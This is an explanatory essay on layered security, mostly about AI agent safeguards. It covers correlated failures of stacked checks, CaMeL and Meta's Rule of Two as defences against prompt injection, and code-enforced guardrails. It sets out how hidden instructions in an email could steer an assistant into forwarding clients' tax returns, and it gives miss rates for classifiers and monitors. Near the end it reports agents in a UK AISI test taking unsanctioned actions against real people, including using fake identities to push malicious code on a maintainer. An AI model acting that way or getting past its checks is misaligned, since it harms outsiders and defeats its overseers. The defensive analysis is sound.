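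Once inside, the attackers moved through the network, copied data, and nine days later launched ransomware that locked the company's systems. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country had trouble processing claims for weeks. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of about $22 million and later estimated that the breach affected around 190 million people. Witty testified in May that the company had since turned on multi-factor authentication for every external system.

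As with Equifax, the core made the gap very damaging, because access through one portal led to so much else. The gap itself may well have been small. If a company has 50 portals and protects 49, an auditor could truthfully report 98% coverage. But someone with a stolen password can try all 50 in an afternoon, and the 49 failed attempts barely hinder him unless they set off an alarm that somebody acts on.

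### Grok's image limits

The AI company xAI had the same problem in January 2026 with its chatbot Grok, which is also built into the social network X. Around the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok in public replies to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in little clothing. Grok often did so and posted the results.

The first restriction, on January 9, limited image requests in replies on X to paying subscribers. It did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make such images for free, and free users could still edit images elsewhere on X. On January 14, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. Reporters who tested the separate app over the following days found it could still produce sexualised images of real people.

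These users acted deliberately, but they weren't skilled attackers. Many probably joined in because it took only one public reply, and some wouldn't have bothered to open another app. The early limits may therefore have reduced the number of images considerably, and they certainly made the abuse less visible on X, where the victims and the public had been seeing it. But anyone determined to get such an image of a particular person could still get it from the same company in another way. The two announcements changed what Grok would do in particular places but didn't remove its underlying ability to make the images.

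### Browser sandboxes

The process sandboxes in web browsers come much closer to full coverage. Older browsers ran as a single process (a running program) with all the authority of the user's account. Web pages are complicated, and the code that displays them often contains flaws. A malicious page that exploited one could read or change the user's files.

A modern browser handles pages in separate processes with very few permissions. Such a process can't open the user's files directly and has to send a request to a more trusted part of the browser, which allows or denies it. The operating system blocks any attempt to bypass this check. An attacker who takes complete control of the process that displays a page still needs a second flaw, in the trusted part of the browser or in the operating system, to reach the rest of the computer.

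Google's Chrome had this kind of design when it launched in 2008, but other browsers had to add it later. Internet Explorer's Protected Mode, an early attempt, relied on some of the same Windows mechanisms as UAC. Russinovich claims only that it made it harder for malicious software to change a user's settings, and it stopped working if the user turned UAC off. Mozilla's retrofit of Firefox was more ambitious. The company began moving pages into a separate process for ordinary users in 2016, and in 2017 it dropped its old add-on system. Many of the old add-ons had relied on access to every part of the browser. People lost add-ons they liked, but continuing to support them would have left ways around the new separation.

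Browsers still let pages from different websites share a process. In January 2018, researchers revealed Spectre, a family of processor flaws that could let one page read another's data from the memory they shared. In response, Google turned on site isolation, which gives each site its own process, for almost all desktop Chrome users that year. This increased Chrome's memory use by roughly 10%. Firefox followed in 2021. Phones have less memory, so Chrome at first isolated only some sites on them.

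These retrofits succeeded partly because the operating system restricts every process that handles a page. A browser developer who adds a new image format doesn't have to write a new check to keep that code away from the user's files, whereas PHP's developers had to remember to add the check to each function.

Browsers were also easier to restrict because ordinary web pages had never needed direct access to a user's files. A browser maker could take that access away from the page's process without breaking most websites. Microsoft could not restrict Windows programs as easily, because existing programs expected administrator rights and shared settings.

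Finally, a few companies could make the change for almost everyone. When Google updated Chrome, hundreds of millions of people got the new protection without doing anything, whereas every website has to write its own Content Security Policy. Browser makers have also helped spread encrypted connections. The Web Almanac found that over 98.8% of requests from mobile pages now use encryption, and partly credits browsers for trying an encrypted connection first and warning users when a site doesn't offer one.

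The companies also keep repairing the sandboxes. Microsoft lists Edge's browser sandbox as a security boundary and intends to fix serious flaws in it with security updates, which it doesn't promise for UAC. People still escape browser sandboxes, and well-funded attackers combine several flaws to do it. But attackers have to keep finding new flaws because each update may fix the ones they use.

A browser sandbox restricts a web page's access to the rest of the computer and to other sites, but it doesn't protect a site from scripts on its own pages. If an attacker inserts a script into a bank's page, the script runs in the browser process for the bank's site and can do whatever the customer can do there. This can happen even when the sandbox works as intended, so the bank has to stop the script with its own code or a Content Security Policy.

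## Whether stacked layers fail together

A careful bank will use both, so that the policy can stop a script that gets past the bank's own code. This is defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one can fail without causing harm. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, quote the US nuclear regulator's definition, which calls for "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense". Much of the benefit depends on the layers being independent.

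The psychologist James Reason pictured safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and a hazard causes harm only if it passes through a hole in each one. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes open and close at random, and an accident happens when they line up by chance. Reason attributed some holes to mistakes by front-line workers and others to poor management or flawed design. Bad management can make holes in several slices at once, for instance by cutting the maintenance budget for every alarm in a plant. An attacker can also search for a path through all the slices instead of waiting for the holes to line up.

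Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the protection from stacked safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a system has ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten, and harm occurs only if all ten fail. If they fail independently, harm occurs one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, it occurs one time in ten, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. A single safeguard that failed one time in a hundred would then fail a tenth as often as the whole stack.

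Most real safeguards fall between these extremes, and reliability engineers often use a simple formula for them. Let p be the chance that a layer fails and n the number of layers. Let b be the share of each layer's failures that come from a common cause, meaning one condition that disables every layer at once. The chance that all of them fail is then approximately

P = bp + ((1 − b)p)^n

The first term is the chance of the common cause, and the second is the chance that every layer fails for a reason of its own. With p = 10% and b = 10%, the formula gives these results:

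| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

Even a shared fraction of 10% makes three layers about eleven times as likely to fail together as independent layers would be. Adding seven more layers hardly helps, because no number of layers can bring the probability of joint failure below bp, the shared fraction times each layer's failure rate, which is 1% here. Halving the shared fraction to 5% helps much more, lowering the probability for three layers to about 0.59%.

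### One cause, several failures

The formula assumes a common cause disables every layer, but it may disable only some of them. On January 23, 1961, a US B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. Ee and colleagues report that this bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, so only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented a nuclear explosion.

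Ee and colleagues use the accident to argue against relying on only a few layers, and the fourth mechanism did prevent a disaster. But the accident also shows why counting layers can be misleading. An engineer who multiplied four small failure rates would have badly underestimated the danger in a crash, because the crash defeated three of the four mechanisms.

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate leaked from a plant in Bhopal while several safeguards were out of service, and killed thousands of people. Months earlier, managers had shut down the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cool. The scrubber, which neutralised escaping gas, was on standby, and workers had disconnected the flare tower, which burned it off, for repairs. The plant's water sprays couldn't reach the height at which the gas escaped.

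The plant's managers had similar reasons to neglect the refrigeration unit, scrubber and flare, even though the three layers used different equipment and could easily have seemed independent. The plant was losing money and had stopped making methyl isocyanate weeks earlier, but about 40 tonnes of the chemical were still in the tank that leaked. If each layer had been out of service 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would have been down together only 0.1% of the time. Even working equipment might not have been enough, since the leak may have been too large for the scrubber and flare.

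### Two checks on the same commands

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, a person and auto mode's classifier each judged the same dangerous commands, which allows a direct test of whether their failures are independent. The published counts are enough to calculate how often both failed on the same command.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
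| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If the two checks were independent, these rates would be about equal, and chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to recognise too, perhaps because they looked more like routine work.

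If the classifier and the human check failed independently, about 100 commands would have gotten past both, but 110 did. Adding a human check like this one would therefore reduce the misses of a company that already used the classifier only from 116 to 110.

The overlap explains only part of this disappointing result. Even if the checks had been independent, the misses would have fallen only to about 100, because people who approve 86% of dangerous commands can't add much to any other safeguard. Adding the classifier to the human check helps far more, cutting the misses from 910 to 110.

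Anthropic compared the classifier with human review but did not ask people to review commands that the classifier had already passed. Reviewers who knew that a classifier had approved a command might trust the classifier and look even less carefully.

### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

Some engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having several people or teams write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions and follows the majority, so that one programmer's mistake does no harm. Airbus used a form of this idea in the 1980s, with two separate programs for the wing flaps and slats of its A310 airliner. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

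Knight and Leveson published an experiment in 1986 in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million cases.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

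Copying is unlikely to explain the shared faults, because they appeared in programs from both universities. One fault concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot one of these two possibilities. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

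Nothing disabled these programs at the same moment, as the crash did at Goldsboro. They failed together because some cases were hard for many of the students. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this, building on earlier work in software reliability. For a case x, let f(x) be the chance that a programmer introduces a flaw and m(x) the chance that a checker misses it. Averaged over all cases, the chance that a flaw gets through is

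P = E[f] × E[m] + Cov(f, m)

The probability that the programmer and the checker both fail is the product of their average failure rates, as if they failed independently, plus a covariance. The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for the programmer tend to be hard for the checker too.

Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each of two checks misses 2% of easy cases and 82% of hard ones. Each check then misses 10% of cases overall, so if their misses were independent across all cases, both would miss 1%. If their misses are independent only within the easy and hard groups, both miss about 6.8% of cases, nearly all of them hard.

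Knight and Leveson's experiment covered only one problem, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. The researchers concluded that writing several versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence suggests, not that it is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the initial tests. At least two of the programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, where about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many treated the circle through three points as the smallest circle that contains them. Using different agents and programming languages didn't remove this mistake.

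Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times. The worst group failed 419 times, so voting prevented the most extreme results, but a group still failed when two of its programs made the same mistake.

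### More guards

After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. In a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. He described three ways that extra guards could backfire, including overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected.

In common-mode error, an extra component brings a fault that can defeat the whole system. Ghaffarzadegan explains this with aircraft engines in *How a System Backfires*. A second engine can keep a plane flying if the first stops, but a fire in either engine could destroy the plane. Similarly, an extra guard might be working for the attackers. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, the chance of at least one traitor is about 5% with five guards and 18% with twenty.

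Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that a traitor also matters less in a larger force. If five guards are fighting three attackers and one guard changes sides, the rest are in serious trouble, but twenty guards could probably cope. A larger force can also have two people present for every critical task. Common-mode error is therefore mainly a problem when one insider can do great damage alone. An email filter with access to the accounting firm's whole inbox creates this risk, because someone who breaks into the filter can read every message.

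Sagan's other problem is shirking, where people do less because they expect others to do the job. In his model, each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, starting from 75% for a guard working alone. Bunn thinks it more plausible that each extra guard lowers the others' effectiveness by a percentage of what remains. The choice makes a huge difference, as the chance that at least one guard succeeds shows:

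| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Each loses 15% per extra guard | Each loses 5% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's version seems too pessimistic, since many sites employ far more than six guards, and those guards presumably provide some protection. But Bunn notes that no public data show how strong the effect is, so the table isn't enough to decide how many guards a site should have. He suggests measuring the effect in exercises with mock attackers, although guards who know they are being tested may be less likely to shirk.

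Shirking could easily affect a review step. Suppose the accounting firm has one reviewer who stops 60% of dangerous emails, about the rate at which Yan's participants blocked unrequested actions. A second, equally careful and independent reviewer would raise this to 84%. But if each relies on the other and their individual rates fall below about 37%, the two together will stop fewer than one reviewer did alone.

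### AI safeguards and AI teams

Dung and Mai ask which AI safety techniques would fail under the same conditions. They check seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals.

Three of the techniques take few resources to apply to current models: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. According to Dung and Mai, these three share five of the seven weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could also fail if a model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training, for instance by learning to behave well only in situations that resemble the training.

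Some combinations of techniques share far fewer weaknesses. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge, who may notice a deception that one of them exposes. Representation engineering adjusts how a model represents concepts such as honesty internally. In Dung and Mai's analysis, the only clear weakness these two techniques share is dangerous generalisation from safety training.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their own judgement rather than measured failure rates. Some of those judgements are inconsistent. Their table treats one technique, iterated amplification, as safe from deception and collusion between AIs, but their text says it may be prone to both. Most of the techniques change the model itself, so they belong to the core rather than the layers around it.

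Many of the layers around AI models are language models too, however, and there is evidence that different models make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

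Forecasting is quite different from spotting a dangerous command, so these figures can't be used to predict how often two filters will fail together. But they give a company good reason to measure that overlap before treating a second model as an independent check, even one from another developer.

Teams of AI agents can also have a problem that resembles shirking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming task either to one agent or to a team with a project manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model. The program had to select which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

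With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two Opus models, but only 1 and 5 points for the other two models tested.

Agents in teams tested the complete program less often than single agents, and when they noticed that it would miss patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. They tended to stay within their assigned part of the work. These differences statistically account for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, but this association doesn't prove that they caused it, and the researchers used another Claude model to identify the behaviour in the agents' records. The pattern was also less clear in a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against views, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at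 3 points.

Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. The best results came from naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

These agents were all Claude models building something together, not separate safeguards against one danger. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer helps more when someone is clearly responsible for the whole system and has the authority to fix it.

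### Checks that use different information

Shared failures make extra layers less valuable, but usually not worthless. In the example with 10% shared failures, all three layers still fail together about a ninth as often as a single layer fails.

In a prompt injection evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, the firm Trajectory Labs tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and no reviewer, and 5.8% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer on. The reviewer therefore seems to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, although OpenAI has since updated it.

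Organisations can also choose layers that are less likely to fail together. Knight and Leveson observe that hardware designers deliberately make their backups different. The designers look for causes that could disable several components at once and change the design to remove those causes or make them less likely.

Using different kinds of checks can make stacked layers less likely to fail together. Ghanem argues that a tool which mechanically tests software for memory errors doesn't depend on a language model's assumptions about correct code. It can therefore catch a flaw that a model wrote and overlooked, but only if the flaw is of a kind the tool covers. A second language model can check for a wider range of problems, but it may have learned from much of the same public data as the first. A human reviewer can also lose some independence by reading the machine's verdict before forming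 an opinion.

Each additional check can also add false alarms. If three filters each block 5% of harmless emails, and their mistakes are independent, together they will block about 14%. Filters that make the same mistakes cause fewer false alarms in total, but they also add less protection because they miss the same harmful emails.

For the accounting firm, the information each check uses may matter more than the number of checks. Additional filters that read the same outgoing email can't distinguish a theft from a genuine request any better than the first. A phone call to the client gives the office manager information that none of the filters had, but she should take the number from the firm's own records, because a thief who wrote the request could have put his own number in it.

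## Constraining the core instead

Even with the phone call, the office manager still has to judge each request. The firm could avoid many of these judgements by limiting what the assistant can do. For example, the mail server's fixed list of recipients blocks email to anyone not on it, whether a thief or a harmless stranger.

A core constraint limits what a system can do, and it holds even if no person or program recognises that an action is bad. It may still involve a check, but the check depends on facts that ordinary software can determine, such as who the recipient is or where a file came from, so it has no miss rate in the way a classifier does. It can still fail if the rule is too loose or the software enforcing it has a flaw, and it usually blocks some harmless actions too.

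### A plan made before reading the email

The recipient list is crude because it treats a lunch invitation and a tax return the same way. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, can apply different rules to different data. It builds on an idea from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a language model receives the user's request and the material it reads as a single stream of text, and that nobody knows a reliable way to make it obey only the request. In 2023 he proposed dividing the work between two models, so that the one deciding what to do never reads anything a stranger wrote.

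Suppose the office manager asks the assistant to send Ms Reed's tax return to the address in her latest email. A thief sent that email in Reed's name, and it contains hidden instructions to forward every client's return.

A "privileged" model reads only the manager's request. It writes a short program with four steps: get Reed's latest email, find the address in it, fetch Reed's tax return, and send the return to that address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. Only the interpreter can use the assistant's tools.

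For the second step, the interpreter passes the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. The hidden instructions may completely control this model's output, but the model can only return text, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the privileged model. The program has no step that fetches the other clients' returns, and nothing in the email can add one. If a program contains alternatives, such as fetching an older return when the sender asks for it, the email can influence which one the interpreter follows, but the manager's request determines which alternatives exist.

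The thief can still make the quarantined model output his own address instead of Reed's, and so receive one tax return. Willison's original design had this flaw, which CaMeL handles by tagging every value in the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the design, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or denies the action. If the tag on Reed's tax return permits only Reed and the firm's staff to read it, the interpreter will not send it to an address the firm has no record of.

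CaMeL can't tell this thief from a client who has changed her address, so it has to refuse both or ask the manager, which brings back a review step. But the manager would see far fewer requests than if she had to approve every email, and each would be a specific question she could settle with a phone call.

Neither model can use the tools without the interpreter, so removing it would not let the assistant act without restrictions. But the interpreter depends on good policies, which someone has to write and maintain. It also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so if the manager pastes a stranger's text into her request, the privileged model treats it as her own words. CaMeL's designers also found some indirect ways for information to leak despite the checks.

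### What CaMeL costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with planted prompt injections. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as the undefended agent, and AI companies charge for both.

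*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss in teams where one agent assigns work to several others. On 112 professional tasks, giving every agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These were different tasks, done by teams, so the results don't show that CaMeL reduces performance more than it used to. Some loss is expected because the privileged model has to write a program for handling a tool's output before seeing any. The researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

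They also adapted AgentDojo for teams and ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended to teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

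The few attacks that got past CaMeL did so between agents, where untrusted text could lose its tag. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a team of agents with any source of untrusted data lacks CaMeL's guarantee even if every agent has the guarantee individually. Their extension preserves the tags when agents pass data to each other. It lowers performance on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points, or by less than one point for the two strongest models.

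The last row shows large drawbacks and no benefit from using CaMeL with GPT-5.5, but the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can keep trying new ones. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which an adapting attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. CaMeL is valuable mainly against attacks that nobody has tried yet, and a benchmark can't measure that protection directly.

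### Two out of three

A firm can also constrain an agent by choosing which tools to give it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to send out the private data. Removing any one of the three features prevents the theft.

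Willison is very sceptical of products that promise to detect 95% of attacks, because an attacker will look for the other 5%. He also lists more than a dozen products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT, from which researchers had shown that attackers could steal data. The vendors fixed most of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route that let data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

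- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

The accounting firm's assistant has A, B and C. The firm could remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, though a thief might take over a client's account and send mail from it. Removing B would keep the clients' files safe but make the assistant useless for answering questions about them. The fixed list of recipients restricts C, and Meta accepts that restriction as a way to satisfy the rule.

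An agent can also change its combination partway through a session. The assistant might research a tax question on the open web, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens a client's file. It could still use what it had learned, but if it had picked up hidden instructions, they could not make it send the file out.

Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if it is supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or through some other reliable check. This exception is large because an assistant that asks about every email complies with the rule even if the manager approves them all by reflex, a danger that Meta acknowledges. Meta also expects that some of the most wanted uses won't fit the rule, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

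### Rules that ordinary software can check

CaMeL needs an unusual design, but many useful constraints are much simpler. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studies "symbolic guardrails", which are fixed rules in program code. For instance, an airline's cancellation tool can check the date and refuse to cancel a flight that has already departed. In the benchmark the paper examined, the tool did not check the date. The rule appeared only in the agent's written instructions, so an agent that overlooked it could cancel the flight.

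The researchers sorted the security and safety requirements for three kinds of assistant by whether fixed rules could enforce them.

| Assistant | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 51 | 42 |
| In-car voice control | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple checks. The 74% figure is a rough guide at best, because trivial and vital requirements count equally and a language model wrote the medical requirements. Some of the simple checks only guarantee that the software asks the user for confirmation, so the outcome still depends on the user's answer.

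Fixed rules did not make the agents less useful. The next table shows how often agents broke an enforceable requirement when they had it only as a written instruction, and how many tasks they completed with and without the rules.

| Test | Tasks with a violation, no rules | Completed, no rules | Completed, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
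| In-car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The rules eliminated violations of these requirements because the software rejected every call that broke one. The airline improvements could be due to chance, as that test had only 50 tasks, but the other two are statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal helps the agent because it can learn from the error message what was wrong and try something else. In auto mode, a retry gives a dangerous action another chance to get past the classifier, whereas a fixed rule gives the same result every time, so the agent can safely retry without limit.

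The other 33 requirements concern things that depend on meaning, such as tone, invented facts and common sense. One is that an airline agent should offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, and a program can't easily decide what counts as asking. The airline could instead require the customer to type the exact word "compensation", which is easy to check but unfair to anyone who writes "I want my money back".

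Often nobody has written down a rule to enforce. In a review of 80 agent safety and security benchmarks, 61% gave the agent no such rules, and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe".

### Fitting rules to existing agents

Anderson thought designers had little chance of retrofitting security to a finished system. Narisetty and colleagues argue that for AI agents, retrofitting is no longer the main problem, because prototypes already exist that enforce rules on an agent without changing it. Two of these, Progent and FORGE, check each action against a set of rules before the action takes effect.

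The claim is true of fairly simple rules. The same paper compares seven designs, four of which, including CaMeL, require developers to rebuild the agent or its planning component. Progent's add-on version can check which tool the agent is trying to use and with what inputs, but not where those inputs came from. It could enforce the accounting firm's list of recipients, but not a rule that a document may go only to the client it concerns, unless the document's name or contents identified that client.

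Such a retrofit can work for the same reason as Anderson's exception, the database whose users could only run queries. An agent with a dozen fixed tools is similarly restricted, since it can act only through a known set of requests. Simple rules limit an agent much less if it can run any command, because it is then more like a user who can write programs.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model on part of AgentDojo. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, but the researchers wrote it by hand and it may have been weak. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

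Many of those calls came from Progent's default setting, in which a language model writes the rules for each task and may loosen them as the work goes on. This setting isn't purely a core constraint, because the limits depend on a model's judgement of what the task needs. A firm could write its own fixed rules instead, but would then have to keep them up to date. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds tools of this kind.

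### Android's memory-safety flaws

These AI defences are only a year or two old, so there is little evidence of how they perform over time. Google has a much longer record with memory-safety flaws, a common type of software flaw. A programmer's mistake in C or C++ can let a program read or write memory outside the area meant for a piece of data, and an attacker may be able to use this to steal information or take over the program. According to the Android Open Source Project's documentation, memory-safety flaws have been the largest source of Android vulnerabilities since the first release.

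Google (2024) describes how the software industry tried to control memory-safety flaws. Companies first fixed flaws as people found them, then added protections that made flaws harder to exploit, and later developed tools that search for flaws automatically. These measures helped, but programmers could keep making the same mistakes, and in 2019 memory-safety flaws still accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities.

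Around that time, the Android team started writing more of its new code in languages, such as Rust, that prevent most of these mistakes. If a Rust program tries to read past the end of a list, it stops without anything having to detect an attack.

By 2024 the share of vulnerabilities due to memory safety had fallen to 24%, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 it fell below 20% for the first time. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall just because other flaws became more common.

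The team achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. In 2024 the majority of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. If the average flaw survives for λ years, the density of flaws in code that is t years old is roughly

density(t) = density(0) × e^(−t/λ)

If flaws have an average lifetime of 2.5 years, five-year-old code has about 14% of its original flaws. The total therefore falls quickly once programmers stop adding new flaws, even if nobody replaces the old code.

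Google was also improving its other protections during these years, so Rust and similar languages may not account for the whole fall in vulnerabilities, though earlier protections had not produced a comparable one. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, while Vander Stoep counts one potential vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, but even nine more would leave its density about 500 times lower than that of C and C++.

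The one potential vulnerability in Android's Rust code also shows why Google keeps its layers. Programmers sometimes need to bypass some of Rust's checks to work with hardware or older code, and about 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections that allow this. The team found the flaw before release, and another safeguard, which places protected gaps between areas of memory, had already made it impossible to exploit.

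Rust seems to have made development easier as well. Developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and reviews took about 25% less time. Google compared changes of similar size made by overlapping groups of developers, though the Rust work may still have been easier in other ways.

CaMeL's drawbacks are harder to avoid because an email assistant needs to send email, and many thefts use that ability. A programming language, by comparison, can forbid reading past the end of a list without taking away anything useful, because a correct program never needs to do that.

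### Open internet access in safety tests

Even specialists in AI risk sometimes give an agent much more authority than its task requires. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. A sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but they had open internet access so that they could download tools.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have taken such actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public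 software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it.

None of the agents broke out of the sandbox. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't settle what the agent is authorised to do there.

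The AISI agents apparently had no private data to protect, so Meta's Rule of Two would probably have allowed them to read web pages and act on the internet. The rule addresses prompt injection, and nobody had injected anything. The agents were trying to complete a difficult task. In some runs, a setup mistake led them to believe they could not complete it within the intended limits, though agents in other runs misbehaved even with correct instructions.

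AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers to measure the models' full abilities, but other safeguards limited the damage. Its security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped the runs within an hour, about three days after the behaviour began. The maintainer refused the malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases human vigilance narrowly prevented it.

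AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access, and is building finer network controls and live monitoring. It could, for instance, give agents a stored copy of the tools they need instead of internet access, so that they could not reach real people. But real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them.

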